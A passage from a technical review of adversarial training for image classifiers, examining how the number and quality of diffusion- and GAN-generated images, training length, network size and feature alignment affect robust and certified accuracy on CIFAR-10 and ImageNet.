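Generated images helped even though the networks in this experiment were pretrained on a great many real photographs, so pretraining without attacks does not remove the need for more images during adversarial training. Pretraining still matters a great deal. ViT-B/16 reached only 48.06% when Huang and colleagues trained it from scratch, almost 7 points less than the pretrained version with generated images.

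Huang and colleagues also tested the networks against attacks that neither had been trained on, in which changes to the image are limited by Euclidean length. Generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy against these attacks from 40.01% to 43.54%, but lowered ViT-B/16's from 53.26% to 50.75%.

It is unclear why Huang and colleagues gained so much more than Gowal and colleagues, since the generator, the networks and the pretraining all differed. *VanillaBench* includes models that are more robust on ImageNet than Huang and colleagues' networks, with robust accuracy of up to 64% under the same limit.

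### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026 the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71%. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, also names it the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier. Neither the leaderboard nor the survey includes the transformer of Wu and colleagues, which scored 1.26 points higher under AutoAttack. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, the 2023 network of Wang and colleagues is still first, with 42.66% after a newer attack lowered its score by 0.01 points. The transformer also scored higher on CIFAR-100, with 44.07%.

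*MeanSparse* (2024) only appears to beat the CIFAR-10 leader. It adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. For each internal feature, it calculates the average value over the training set. If the feature's value for a new image is close to that average, the operation replaces the value with the average. Small changes around the average then have no effect on later layers, so an attacker should find it harder to exploit them. Applied to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the operation raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%.

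The same operation also interferes with gradient attacks, because the gradient is zero wherever the operation replaces a range of values with a constant. A standard remedy is to run the network unchanged but substitute a smoother operation when calculating the gradient. With this remedy, the attack lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

The same thing happened with the two other networks to which the leaderboards show this operation applied:

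| Dataset and network | AutoAttack score without the operation | AutoAttack score with it | Lowest known score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain disappeared under the stronger attack. AutoAttack had overestimated robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points, about as much as the improvement from 2023 to 2024. The main CIFAR-10 records come from plain adversarially trained networks, which are less exposed to this problem.

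Other evidence does not depend on the strength of an attack. Some networks are designed to limit their Lipschitz constant, which can allow a proof that no change to a given image within the allowed size alters the network's decision. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that such a network classifies correctly with a proof, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, generated images have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points.

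## Experiments that vary the number of generated images

The clearest evidence on the number of images comes from ten training runs by Wang and colleagues. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs per run, using between zero and 50 million images generated by EDM. In the runs with generated images, these made up 35,000 of the 50,000 images in every epoch, so a larger set meant only that each one appeared less often.

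| Generated images | Average showings of each | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
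| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

A tenfold increase in generated images adds much less robust accuracy when the starting number is larger. Going from 50,000 to 500,000 images added 7.05 points at the best epoch, and going from 100,000 to one million added 4.50. The gain was 1.29 points from 500,000 to 5 million, 0.84 from one million to 10 million, and 0.48 from 5 million to 50 million. The first million images account for 9.0 of the 10.2 points that 50 million images added.

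Repeated runs vary by only about 0.12 points, so the 1.18-point gain in robust accuracy from one million to 50 million images is almost certainly real, but the steps from 5 to 10 million and from 10 to 20 million are too small to distinguish from chance. Clean accuracy levelled off even earlier, rising from 84.55% without generated images to 91.13% with one million and 91.24% with 50 million.

Robust overfitting disappeared over the same range. Without generated images, the network lost 9.08 points of robust accuracy between its best epoch and its last. With 100,000 images it lost 5.43, with 200,000 it lost 0.80, and with 500,000 it lost nothing. The best epoch moved from 91 to 395, so the network benefited from about four times as much training. Part of the 8.4-point gain from the first 500,000 images may come from the network improving for more epochs and not directly from the variety of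 the images.

The shape of the curve doesn't show what limits accuracy where it flattens. In Xing and colleagues' formula, returns diminish whether the generator is perfect or biased, and a network that is too small or trained too briefly would also produce a plateau.

### Images the network never saw

In 400 epochs, the network trains on 400 × 35,000 = 14 million generated images, including repeats, so it cannot have used all the images in either the 20-million or the 50-million set. The last two rows of the table are therefore almost the same experiment, and the 0.26-point difference between them may well be due to chance. A set of a billion images would have made no further difference, because nearly every generated image the network trained on was already new to it.

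Above one million images, then, the series measures how much repeating images lowers robust accuracy. With one million images, the network sees each about 14 times, and with 50 million it rarely sees any image twice. Replacing the repeats with new images raised robust accuracy by about 1.2 points, which is roughly the most that a larger set from the same generator could add to the one-million result at this length of training.

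The step from one million to 5 million images is harder to interpret than the steps between larger sets, because Wang and colleagues filtered only the one-million set. They generated 5 million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% for each class. Filtering probably removes images that don't resemble their class, which would make the one-million set better than a random one and hide some of the benefit of more images. But it may also remove unusual images that a robust classifier could learn from, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. The 0.70-point gain therefore reflects both the number of images and the selection.

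### Longer training with the same images

If the network saw too few of the images to benefit from them, larger sets should help more in longer runs. Several experiments by Wang and colleagues make it possible to check this for WRN-28-10:

| Epochs | Generated images seen, with repeats | 1 million | 5 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14 million | 63.35% | 64.05% | 64.27% | 64.53% |
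| 800 | 28 to 32 million | 63.96% | 65.40% | 65.66% | – |
| 1,600 | 64 million | – | 66.34% | 67.14% | 67.17% |

Training for 800 epochs instead of 400 added 0.61 points with one million images and 1.35 points with 5 million. Increasing the number of images from one million to 5 million added 0.70 points at 400 epochs and 1.44 at 800. The gain from increasing it from 5 million to 20 million grew from 0.22 points at 400 epochs to 0.80 at 1,600. Batch sizes and the share of generated images differ somewhat across the table, so the exact differences are uncertain, but longer training consistently increased the gain from more images. The number of images at which accuracy levels off therefore depends on how long the network trains.

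The plateau remains, however. Training for 1,600 epochs uses 64 million generated images, counting repeats, which is enough to go through the largest set once. That set, of 50 million images, gave only 0.03 points more than a set of 20 million, in which each image was used about three times, so images left out of training cannot explain the plateau. For this network and this length of training, 20 million images from EDM were enough.

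Another series kept the set at 20 million images and varied only the number of epochs:

| Epochs | Average showings of each generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.8 | 63.69% |
| 800 | 1.6 | 65.66% |
| 1,200 | 2.4 | 66.31% |
| 1,600 | 3.2 | 67.14% |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 67.22% |
| 2,400 | 4.8 | 67.31% |

Longer training raised accuracy by 3.6 points with no new images. However, these runs used batches of 2,048 images, so they made fewer weight updates per epoch than an earlier run with batches of 512, which had reached 64.27% after 400 epochs. Compared with that run, the gain is closer to 3.0 points, still more than twice what the network gained at 400 epochs when the set grew from one million images to 50 million. Much of the plateau in the first series therefore came from limited computation. Without generated images, longer training had lowered accuracy.

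Longer training also has diminishing returns. The first doubling added 1.97 points and the second 1.48, but the last 800 epochs added only 0.17. WRN-28-10 seems to level off a little above 67% with these images.

Repeated training on the original photographs does not seem to have caused this second plateau. In the longest run, the network trained on each photograph about 480 times, but its accuracy at the final epoch was within 0.01 points of its best. Without generated images, accuracy had started to fall after fewer than 90 uses of each photograph. Mixing in enough generated images evidently prevents the fall in accuracy that repetition would otherwise cause.

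### Larger networks with the same images

WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10. If WRN-28-10 is too small to use all the images, the larger network should be ahead by more as the images and training increase. The results of Wang and colleagues with EDM images fit this prediction, but those of Gowal and colleagues with DDPM images do not:

| Generated images | Epochs | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Difference |
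|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, EDM | 400 | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.19 |
| 5 million, EDM | 800 | 65.53% | 67.92% | 2.39 |
| 50 million, EDM | 1,600 and 2,000 | 67.17% | 70.69% | 3.52 |
| 1 million, DDPM | 400 | 60.73% | 63.58% | 2.85 |
| 100 million, DDPM | 2,000 | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.72 |

In the third row, the larger network trained for 400 more epochs. That probably explains little of its lead, since WRN-28-10 gained only 0.08 points between 1,600 and 2,000 epochs in the series with 20 million images. The larger network's lead therefore grew with EDM images but stayed almost constant with DDPM images. The lead was already 2.70 points without any generated images.

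One possible explanation is that errors in DDPM's images limited both networks, so the larger one had little more to gain. Three comparisons with EDM images and two with DDPM images are too few to establish this. It is safer to conclude that a larger network adds 2 to 3.5 points whatever the number of images, and may add more when the images are good and the training is long. More images can also partly make up for a smaller network. Sehwag and colleagues reached 55.7% with ten million DDPM images and ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters. Rice and colleagues had reached 53.4% with a network 16 times as large and no generated images.

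Results on ImageNet are further evidence that larger models benefit more from generated images. In an experiment by Gowal and colleagues, generated images raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152 by 0.86 points, but raised that of the shallower ResNet-50 by only 0.18 points, from 42.57% to 42.75%.

Longer training reduced the benefit of generated images on ImageNet, the opposite of its effect on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs, the generated images had raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy by 2.27 points, from 40.04% to 42.31%. After 200 epochs, the gain was only 0.86 points. The likely reason is that generated images help most when a network has little left to learn from the original ones, and ImageNet is so large that the network trained without generated images was still learning from its photographs. That network improved by 4.4 points when the training time doubled, whereas a CIFAR-10 network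 would have been overfitting.

Recent studies rarely isolate the number of images. In 2026 Huang and colleagues reported results for CIFAR-10 with zero, one million, 20 million and 50 million generated images, but the network or the number of epochs also differs between these results. Their transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 66.41% robust accuracy after 500 epochs with 20 million images. Wu and colleagues had reached 71.31% with the same architecture after 2,000 epochs with 50 million. Judging by the results for WRN-28-10, most of this 4.9-point difference probably comes from longer training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers a far wider range, from 1.2 million to 22 billion training images, but it compares existing models that were trained in different ways on real images.

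### The argument from training accuracy

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the size of the network, and their main evidence is its accuracy on the training images. Without generated images, the training loss approached zero by the end of training, so the network resisted almost every attack on its training images. They put the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test images at nearly 60 points, but it cannot be more than 53.5, since robust test accuracy was 46.5% under the same kind of attack. As they added generated images, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Beyond about 500,000 generated images, adding more no longer narrowed the gap.

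The reasoning behind the argument can be made exact. Let A(f) be the robust accuracy of a network f on new images, let f* be the best network of a given size, and let f̂ be the network of that size that scores highest on the training images. If training and test images come from the same distribution, then on average over possible training sets

$$\text{training accuracy of } \hat f \;\ge\; A(f^*) \;\ge\; A(\hat f)$$

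The left inequality holds because f̂ does at least as well as f* on the training images. On average, f* does equally well on training images and new ones, since it was chosen independently of the training set. The right inequality holds because no network of that size does better than f* on new images. The best accuracy achievable with any number of samples therefore lies between the training accuracy and the test accuracy. If a network scored 68% on its training images and 64% on test images, more samples could add at most 4 points, because even the best network of that size would score no more than 68% on new images.

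This would be strong evidence against a shortage of samples, but neither of its assumptions holds in these experiments. One is that training finds the network that best fits the training images. Training for 400 epochs does not find that network, because WRN-28-10 kept improving for at least another 1,200 epochs. Low training accuracy after 400 epochs is therefore partly a sign of short training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training can help the network use the images. A network that makes many errors on its training images is not limited mainly by memorization, but the errors alone do not show whether it is too small or has trained too little.

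The other assumption is that training and test images come from the same distribution, but the test images are real photographs and 70% of the training images are generated. Average accuracy on the training mixture can hide a large gap between the original training photographs and new ones. Suppose a network resists attacks on 90% of the original training images, which it has seen 120 times each, but on only 60% of the generated ones. Its accuracy on the mixture is 69%, only 4.5 points above a test accuracy of 64.5%. But its accuracy on the original training images is more than 25 points above its test accuracy, and additional real photographs might still help a lot.

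With the largest sets, the network is seeing most generated images for the first time when it trains on them. Accuracy measured when they are first shown is in effect a test score on the generator's distribution, and would be close to the score on other new images from the generator even if the network had memorized every original photograph. Some of the fall in training accuracy therefore occurs just because the network sees each image fewer times.

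The generated images may also be easier or harder to classify than photographs. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found diffusion-model images easier to classify than real ones. Wang and colleagues conclude from the falling training accuracy that EDM's images include some that are hard to classify robustly. These findings are compatible, because a set of images can be easier on average and still contain hard ones. If generated images are easier, equal accuracy on generated training images and real test images would not mean that the network had generalized perfectly.

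To settle the question, researchers would have to measure robust accuracy separately on original training images, generated training images, new generated images and real test images. The difference between the original training images and the real test images would show how much the network had memorized the originals. The difference between the two generated groups would show whether it needed more generated images.

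### Training on generated images alone

Gowal and colleagues measured two of these groups after removing the original images from training altogether. They trained WRN-28-10 on varying numbers of generated images, then attacked it on the CIFAR-10 test set and on 10,000 new images from the same generator. More training images generally improved accuracy on both. These are the results with one million images:

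| Generator | New generated images | CIFAR-10 test images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 64.17% | 58.43% | 5.74 |
| BigGAN | 94.95% | 43.34% | 51.61 |

The BigGAN result shows that a large sample from the wrong distribution can achieve little. The network resisted attacks on 95% of new BigGAN images, so it had enough samples to learn that distribution and enough capacity to represent it, but it failed on more than half of the photographs. More BigGAN images could raise its robust accuracy on BigGAN's own distribution by at most 5 points, and there is no reason to expect them to close the 51.61-point gap between its robust accuracy on BigGAN images and on photographs.

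For DDPM the difference is much smaller, at 5.74 points. Distribution shift may not account for all of it, because DDPM's images may be easier to classify. Even a network trained on unlimited real photographs might score higher on DDPM images than on real ones. The DDPM-trained network failed on about 36% of DDPM's own images and 42% of the photographs. Most of its errors would therefore remain even if the test images came from the generator, so a mismatch between the two distributions cannot be the only reason for them. The network may have needed more DDPM images, a larger architecture or longer training, or the attacks may have left some images without a clear class.

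Sehwag and colleagues ran a similar experiment over a much wider range, training ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and 10 million images from another generator, StyleGAN. They tested it on 100,000 new StyleGAN images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. As they added training images, clean and robust accuracy kept rising on both test sets, and the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training shrank. This loss almost disappeared in an easier version of the task with only automobiles and trucks.

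These results seem to conflict with the early plateau in the runs of Wang and colleagues, especially since ResNet-18 is the smaller network. Differences in computation may explain this. Sehwag and colleagues note that the computation needed for their training grows almost in proportion to the number of images, which suggests that they trained longer on larger sets. They also used only generated images, with no original photographs. To save time, they trained and tested with only four attack steps, so some of the measured robustness might not hold against a stronger attack. Still, the experiment shows that a small network can keep benefiting from more images when it trains longer on larger sets.

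### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is a useful check because a weak attack cannot inflate it. Sehwag and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, the method guarantees, with high probability, that no change to the image below a certain size would alter the result. For changes with a Euclidean size of up to about 110/255, Carmon and colleagues had certified 58.6% of CIFAR-10 test images without extra data and 63.8% with 500,000 extra photographs. Sehwag and colleagues certified 66.2% at the same limit with 10 million DDPM images. That is 20 times the number of extra photographs, so the result doesn't show that a generated image is as useful as a photograph.

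Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) compared different numbers of images most systematically, in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. They trained four kinds of network with a limited Lipschitz constant. In such networks, the difference between the two highest class scores gives a distance within which no attack can change the decision. They used the EDM images published by Wang and colleagues, and again showed the network 35,000 of them per epoch. The table gives certified accuracy for the longest run of each kind, using the largest version where they tested several sizes. LOT and GloroNet are certified against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255, and the other two networks against the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value.

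| Network | Epochs | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 600 | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet | 2,400 | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |
| SortNet, without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |

Altstidl and colleagues tested 21 combinations of size and training length for LOT and GloroNet. On average, the first million generated images added 2.8 points of certified accuracy and the next nine million added 0.1. Changes as minor as a different random seed can shift results by 0.5 to 1 point, so there is no sign that the extra nine million helped.

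Two of the doubts about the WRN-28-10 runs do not apply here. Altstidl and colleagues picked their one million images at random from the 5 million to avoid the effects of filtering. Training also lasted long enough for the networks to use the larger sets. In 6,000 epochs, SortNet trains on 210 million generated images, counting repeats, so it uses each image about 21 times with the 10-million set and about 210 times with the one-million set. Its certified accuracy was practically the same in both cases.

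The size of the gain depended on how much the network had overfitted without generated images. Altstidl and colleagues measured this by the difference between clean accuracy on the training and test images. The larger the difference was, the more the generated images helped, and afterwards it was mostly gone, whether they had used one million images or 10 million. SortNet illustrates this well because it normally uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. The figures below are for 3,000 epochs:

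| SortNet | Clean accuracy gap between training and test images, no generated images | Certified accuracy, no generated images | Best certified accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 4.16 points | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| Without dropout | 12.89 points | 37.44% | 41.71% |

Removing dropout lowered accuracy by more than two points without generated images, but did no harm with them and may have helped slightly. The generated images prevented memorization in place of dropout, so the network could use the capacity that dropout had held back. Altstidl and colleagues expect that the number of images will not matter once there are enough to close the gap.

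They also found that the number of epochs had the most consistent effect on certified accuracy when they used generated images. With 5 million generated images, the largest LOT network's certified accuracy rose from 67.47% after 200 epochs to 69.05% after 600, but without any it fell from 64.53% to 64.39%. WRN-28-10 showed the same pattern, with larger changes.

More images stop helping at a different point for each kind of network. The designs that make certification possible also restrict what a network can memorize, so these networks need fewer images to prevent overfitting. Their certified accuracy never fell by more than half a point on average after its best epoch. One million images was enough for them even in very long runs, whereas WRN-28-10 still gained 1.44 points from 5 million images after only 800 epochs.

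## Experiments that vary the generator and the signal taken from it

When the number of generated images stays at one million and only the generator changes, the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from less than one point to more than six. The number of images alone therefore doesn't predict the gain well.

### Five generators at one million images

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with one million images from each of five generators, all fitted only to the CIFAR-10 training images. Two were the Gaussian model that produces coloured blurs and the diffusion model DDPM. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short codes and turn random codes into new images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Without generated images,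 WRN-28-10 had 54.44% robust accuracy.

| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour in training set | In test set | Among generated images | Coverage of test set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blurs | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 55.99% |
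| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 60.73% |

The middle columns show two measures that Gowal and colleagues devised because they expected useful images to be varied and to add something to the training set. To measure complementarity, they took 10,000 images from a generator and used Inception network features to find each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. With an ideal generator, a third of the neighbours would fall in each group. Many neighbours in the training set would suggest copying, and many among the generated images would suggest that those images resemble each other more than they resemble photographs. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, is an example of copying, with 90% of its images closest to a training image and only 4%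 closest to a test image. Coverage is the share of test images that are the nearest neighbour of at least one generated image.

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but DDPM's images gave 2.56 points more robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorized its training images, but the evidence is weak. StyleGAN2's images were 0.9 points more likely to have their nearest neighbour in the training set than in the test set, which is little more than chance would produce with 10,000 images. Coverage is somewhat better evidence, since StyleGAN2's images covered 50.16% of the training images and 48.29% of the test images, while DDPM's covered the same share of both. Test-set coverage ranks all five generators in the same order as robust accuracy, but StyleGAN2 and DDPM differ by less than a point in coverage, which does not explain why their robust accuracies are so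 far apart.

### Image quality within diffusion models

Wang and colleagues varied image quality without retraining the generator. A diffusion model produces poorer images when it removes the noise in fewer steps, so they generated sets of images using between 5 and 40 steps and trained WRN-28-10 on one million images from each set. They also compared class-conditional and unconditional versions of EDM, using an ordinary classifier to label the unconditional model's images. Finally, they tried two ways of sampling from an older unconditional diffusion model.

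| Diffusion model | Sampling | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, class-conditional | 5 steps | 35.54 | 57.78% |
| EDM, class-conditional | 10 steps | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| EDM, class-conditional | 20 steps | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| EDM, class-conditional | 40 steps | 1.88 | 63.03% |
| EDM, unconditional | 5 steps | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| EDM, unconditional | 10 steps | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| EDM, unconditional | 20 steps | 1.96 | 62.45% |
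| Older model, unconditional | original method | 10.06 | 60.53% |
| Older model, unconditional | EDM's method | 2.98 | 61.46% |

Among the unconditional sets in the table, and separately among the class-conditional sets, a lower FID always went with higher robust accuracy. Lowering FID from 35.54 to 2.48 added 5.0 points of robust accuracy, and lowering it further to 1.82 added only 0.5.

Even the five-step images raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points from the 54.37% that the network reached without generated images. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, BigGAN's images raised it by only 1.6 points, despite a much better FID of 13.78. The two experiments started from almost the same accuracy, so the relation between FID and robust accuracy seems to depend on the kind of generator. Wang and colleagues' confidence filter may explain part of the difference, since it probably removed many of the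 worst five-step images.

Class conditioning also improved accuracy more than expected from the change in FID. At 20 steps, it added 0.90 points of robust accuracy and 1.36 points of clean accuracy, although FID improved by only 0.14. Class-conditional images made in ten steps gave higher robust accuracy than any unconditional set, including those with clearly lower FID. This is probably because the class-conditional images match their labels better, which FID does not measure because it is computed without labels.

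A generator's training data can matter more than its quality. On TinyImageNet, Gowal and colleagues reached 26.66% robust accuracy with an older diffusion model trained on the full ImageNet dataset, compared with 23.40% for Wang and colleagues, who used EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone. However, Gowal and colleagues also trained the classifier for twice as many epochs.

### FID and ARC across kinds of generator

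Sehwag and colleagues tested whether FID predicts how useful a generator is. They trained ResNet-18 on one million images from each of seven generators, with no original photographs, and measured robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Six of the generators were GANs, and the seventh, DDPM, was a diffusion model. The same network trained on the 50,000 original photographs had 48.7% robust accuracy.

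| Generator | Source of labels | FID | ARC | Clean accuracy after ordinary training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 94.8% | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | generator | 2.92 | 0.32 | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 92.7% | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | generator | 4.30 | 1.30 | 87.4% | 33.7% |
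| NDA | generator | 12.61 | 1.43 | 84.9% | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | generator | 4.61 | 1.55 | 86.7% | 32.4% |

Only DDPM's million images produced higher robust accuracy than the 50,000 photographs. FID was a poor predictor of how the generators ranked. WGAN-ALP had the worst FID of the seven generators but came third, and DiffBigGAN had the fourth-best FID but came last. Computing FID with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 did not improve the prediction.

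Sehwag and colleagues proposed another measure, ARC, based on a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. An ordinary discriminator is little use for ranking generators, because ResNet-18 could recognize images from all seven at least 98% of the time. They therefore trained discriminators against an attacker who may change every image by up to ε. If generated images lie very close to real ones, tiny changes make the two kinds indistinguishable and the discriminator's accuracy soon falls to 50%. If they lie far apart, the discriminator can resist larger changes. ARC adds up the discriminator's advantage over guessing across all sizes of change:

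$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty \Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon(D,\tilde D)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here Racc* is the accuracy of the best possible discriminator under attack, D is the distribution of real images, and D̃ is the generator's distribution. A lower ARC means a closer match between the two distributions. ARC is at most a quarter of the Wasserstein distance that bounds the distribution-shift penalty, so a low ARC suggests that the penalty is small but doesn't guarantee it.

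ARC ranked all seven generators in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 times. It also fits the small differences in the first experiment, because it clearly separates DDPM from StyleGAN and FID does not. But the comparison included only one diffusion model, so it is unknown whether ARC could rank the diffusion models that researchers now choose between. FID ranked such models quite well in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

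Labels may account for part of FID's failure. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN produce images without labels, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled them with a classifier that is right on 99.0% of CIFAR-10 test images. The other four generators supplied their own labels. The three sets labelled by the classifier gave the three highest clean accuracies after ordinary training, even though two of those generators have poor FIDs. Labels can't be the whole explanation, because ARC doesn't use them either and still predicted the order of robust accuracy.

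A generator's value also depends on how its images are used in training. When Sehwag and colleagues added StyleGAN images to the original photographs, the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 fell from 53.1% to 52.5%, while DDPM images raised it to 60.6%. Gowal and colleagues had gained 3.7 points from StyleGAN2, but they chose the best mixture of original and generated images for each generator, whereas Sehwag and colleagues chose their weighting using DDPM. On other datasets the advantage of diffusion models was small. For CelebA, a dataset of faces, robust accuracy was 63.4% with a diffusion model, 63.1% with a GAN and 60.2% without generated images.

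### Selecting and guiding the images

If some generated images are more useful than others, choosing the useful ones might replace generating more. Sehwag and colleagues used their discriminator to give each DDPM image a "synthetic score", which was lower for images closer to real photographs. They sorted six million images by score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained ResNet-18 on each group together with the original photographs. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher with the lowest-scoring group than with the highest-scoring one.

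In practice the gain was much smaller. Choosing the best 10 million of 15 million images instead of a random 10 million raised robust accuracy from 55.6% to 55.7% for ResNet-18 and from 60.3% to 60.6% for WRN-34-10. This selection discards only a third of the images, so most of the set stays the same. Stricter selection would improve average image quality, but it would leave fewer images or require generating many more.

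Ouyang and colleagues tried to make better images from the start. In their Gaussian model, a generator that places the classes farther apart than they really are can be more useful than real samples. To get a similar effect with photographs, they added a contrastive loss to the diffusion process. This loss is low when an image's features are close to those of a chosen partner and far from those of the other images in the batch. At every denoising step, its gradient shifts the image slightly, so the finished images should be easier to tell apart. The diffusion model does not need to be retrained.

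They compared guided and unguided images on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, repeating each run three times. DDIM is a faster way of sampling from DDPM.

| Generated images | DDIM | DDIM, guided | DDPM | DDPM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% | 56.60% | 56.30% | 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% | 58.24% | 58.28% | 58.62% |
| 1 million | 59.85% | 59.99% | 59.03% | 59.74% |

Guidance added 0.3 points on average and slightly lowered accuracy in one case. Using a million images instead of 50,000 added about 3 points. In the Gaussian simulations, which did not use guidance, placing the classes farther apart helped most when examples were few. Guidance on CIFAR-10 showed no such pattern. The results are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect of guidance is so small that several of the differences could be due to chance.

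The synthetic score favours images that look like real photographs, while contrastive guidance makes the classes more distinct than they are in photographs. Both helped a little, but far less than replacing a GAN with a diffusion model.

### Learning from the generator's internal features

Images are only one way to use what a diffusion model has learned. To remove noise from a picture, the model has to compute features that describe its content, and a classifier could learn from those features directly. Huang and colleagues added this to adversarial training in four steps:

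1. Add a small amount of noise to the unattacked image, pass it through the diffusion model and record the values in a middle layer. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed.
2. Attack the image, pass it through the classifier and record the classifier's features.
3. Use a small additional network to translate the classifier's features into the space of the diffusion features.
4. Add a term to the training loss that rewards similarity between the two.

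The classifier thus learns to compute from an attacked image something close to what the diffusion model computes from the original. After training, the classifier runs without the diffusion model or the additional network. On CIFAR-10, alignment slowed training by about 4%.

| Dataset and classifier | Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
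| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 100 | 49.40% | 51.77% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 100 | 54.34% | 56.42% |
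| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | none | 100 | 51.62% | 52.95% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 100 | 54.88% | 55.53% |

The result with 20 million images and WRN-28-10 is the most informative about the plateau. Wang and colleagues had found that this network gains almost nothing from 50 million EDM images instead of 20 million, and very little from training beyond 1,600 epochs. Alignment still raised robust accuracy by 0.55 points and clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%. It added no new photographs, because the features came from the same EDM model that had generated the 20 million images. The network had evidently not learned everything useful from the generator through the images alone, so the generator can still improve accuracy after adding more images stops helping.

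The gain from alignment is small, however, and does not replace the gain from generated images. On CIFAR-10, alignment without generated images added 2.4 points, compared with 9 points from a million EDM images. When training already included a million images, alignment added 0.74 points, about as much as Wang and colleagues had gained by using 5 million images instead of one million. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B gained 2.4 points from alignment, 4.9 from generated images and 7.0 from both together, so the two gains were nearly additive.

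Alignment also improved resistance to attacks not used in training. On ImageNet, generated images had lowered ViT-B/16's robust accuracy against Euclidean attacks to 50.75%. Alignment raised it to 55.81%, above its level without generated images.

Two controls suggest that these features are useful because the network learned to generate images. Huang and colleagues took the part of EDM's network that computes the features and trained it to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. With this network as the target, WRN-28-10 reached 62.62%, which is worse than with no alignment. They also tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, which learn general visual features without diffusion. On ImageNet, adversarial training with these targets collapsed within a few epochs, even with much less weight on the alignment term.

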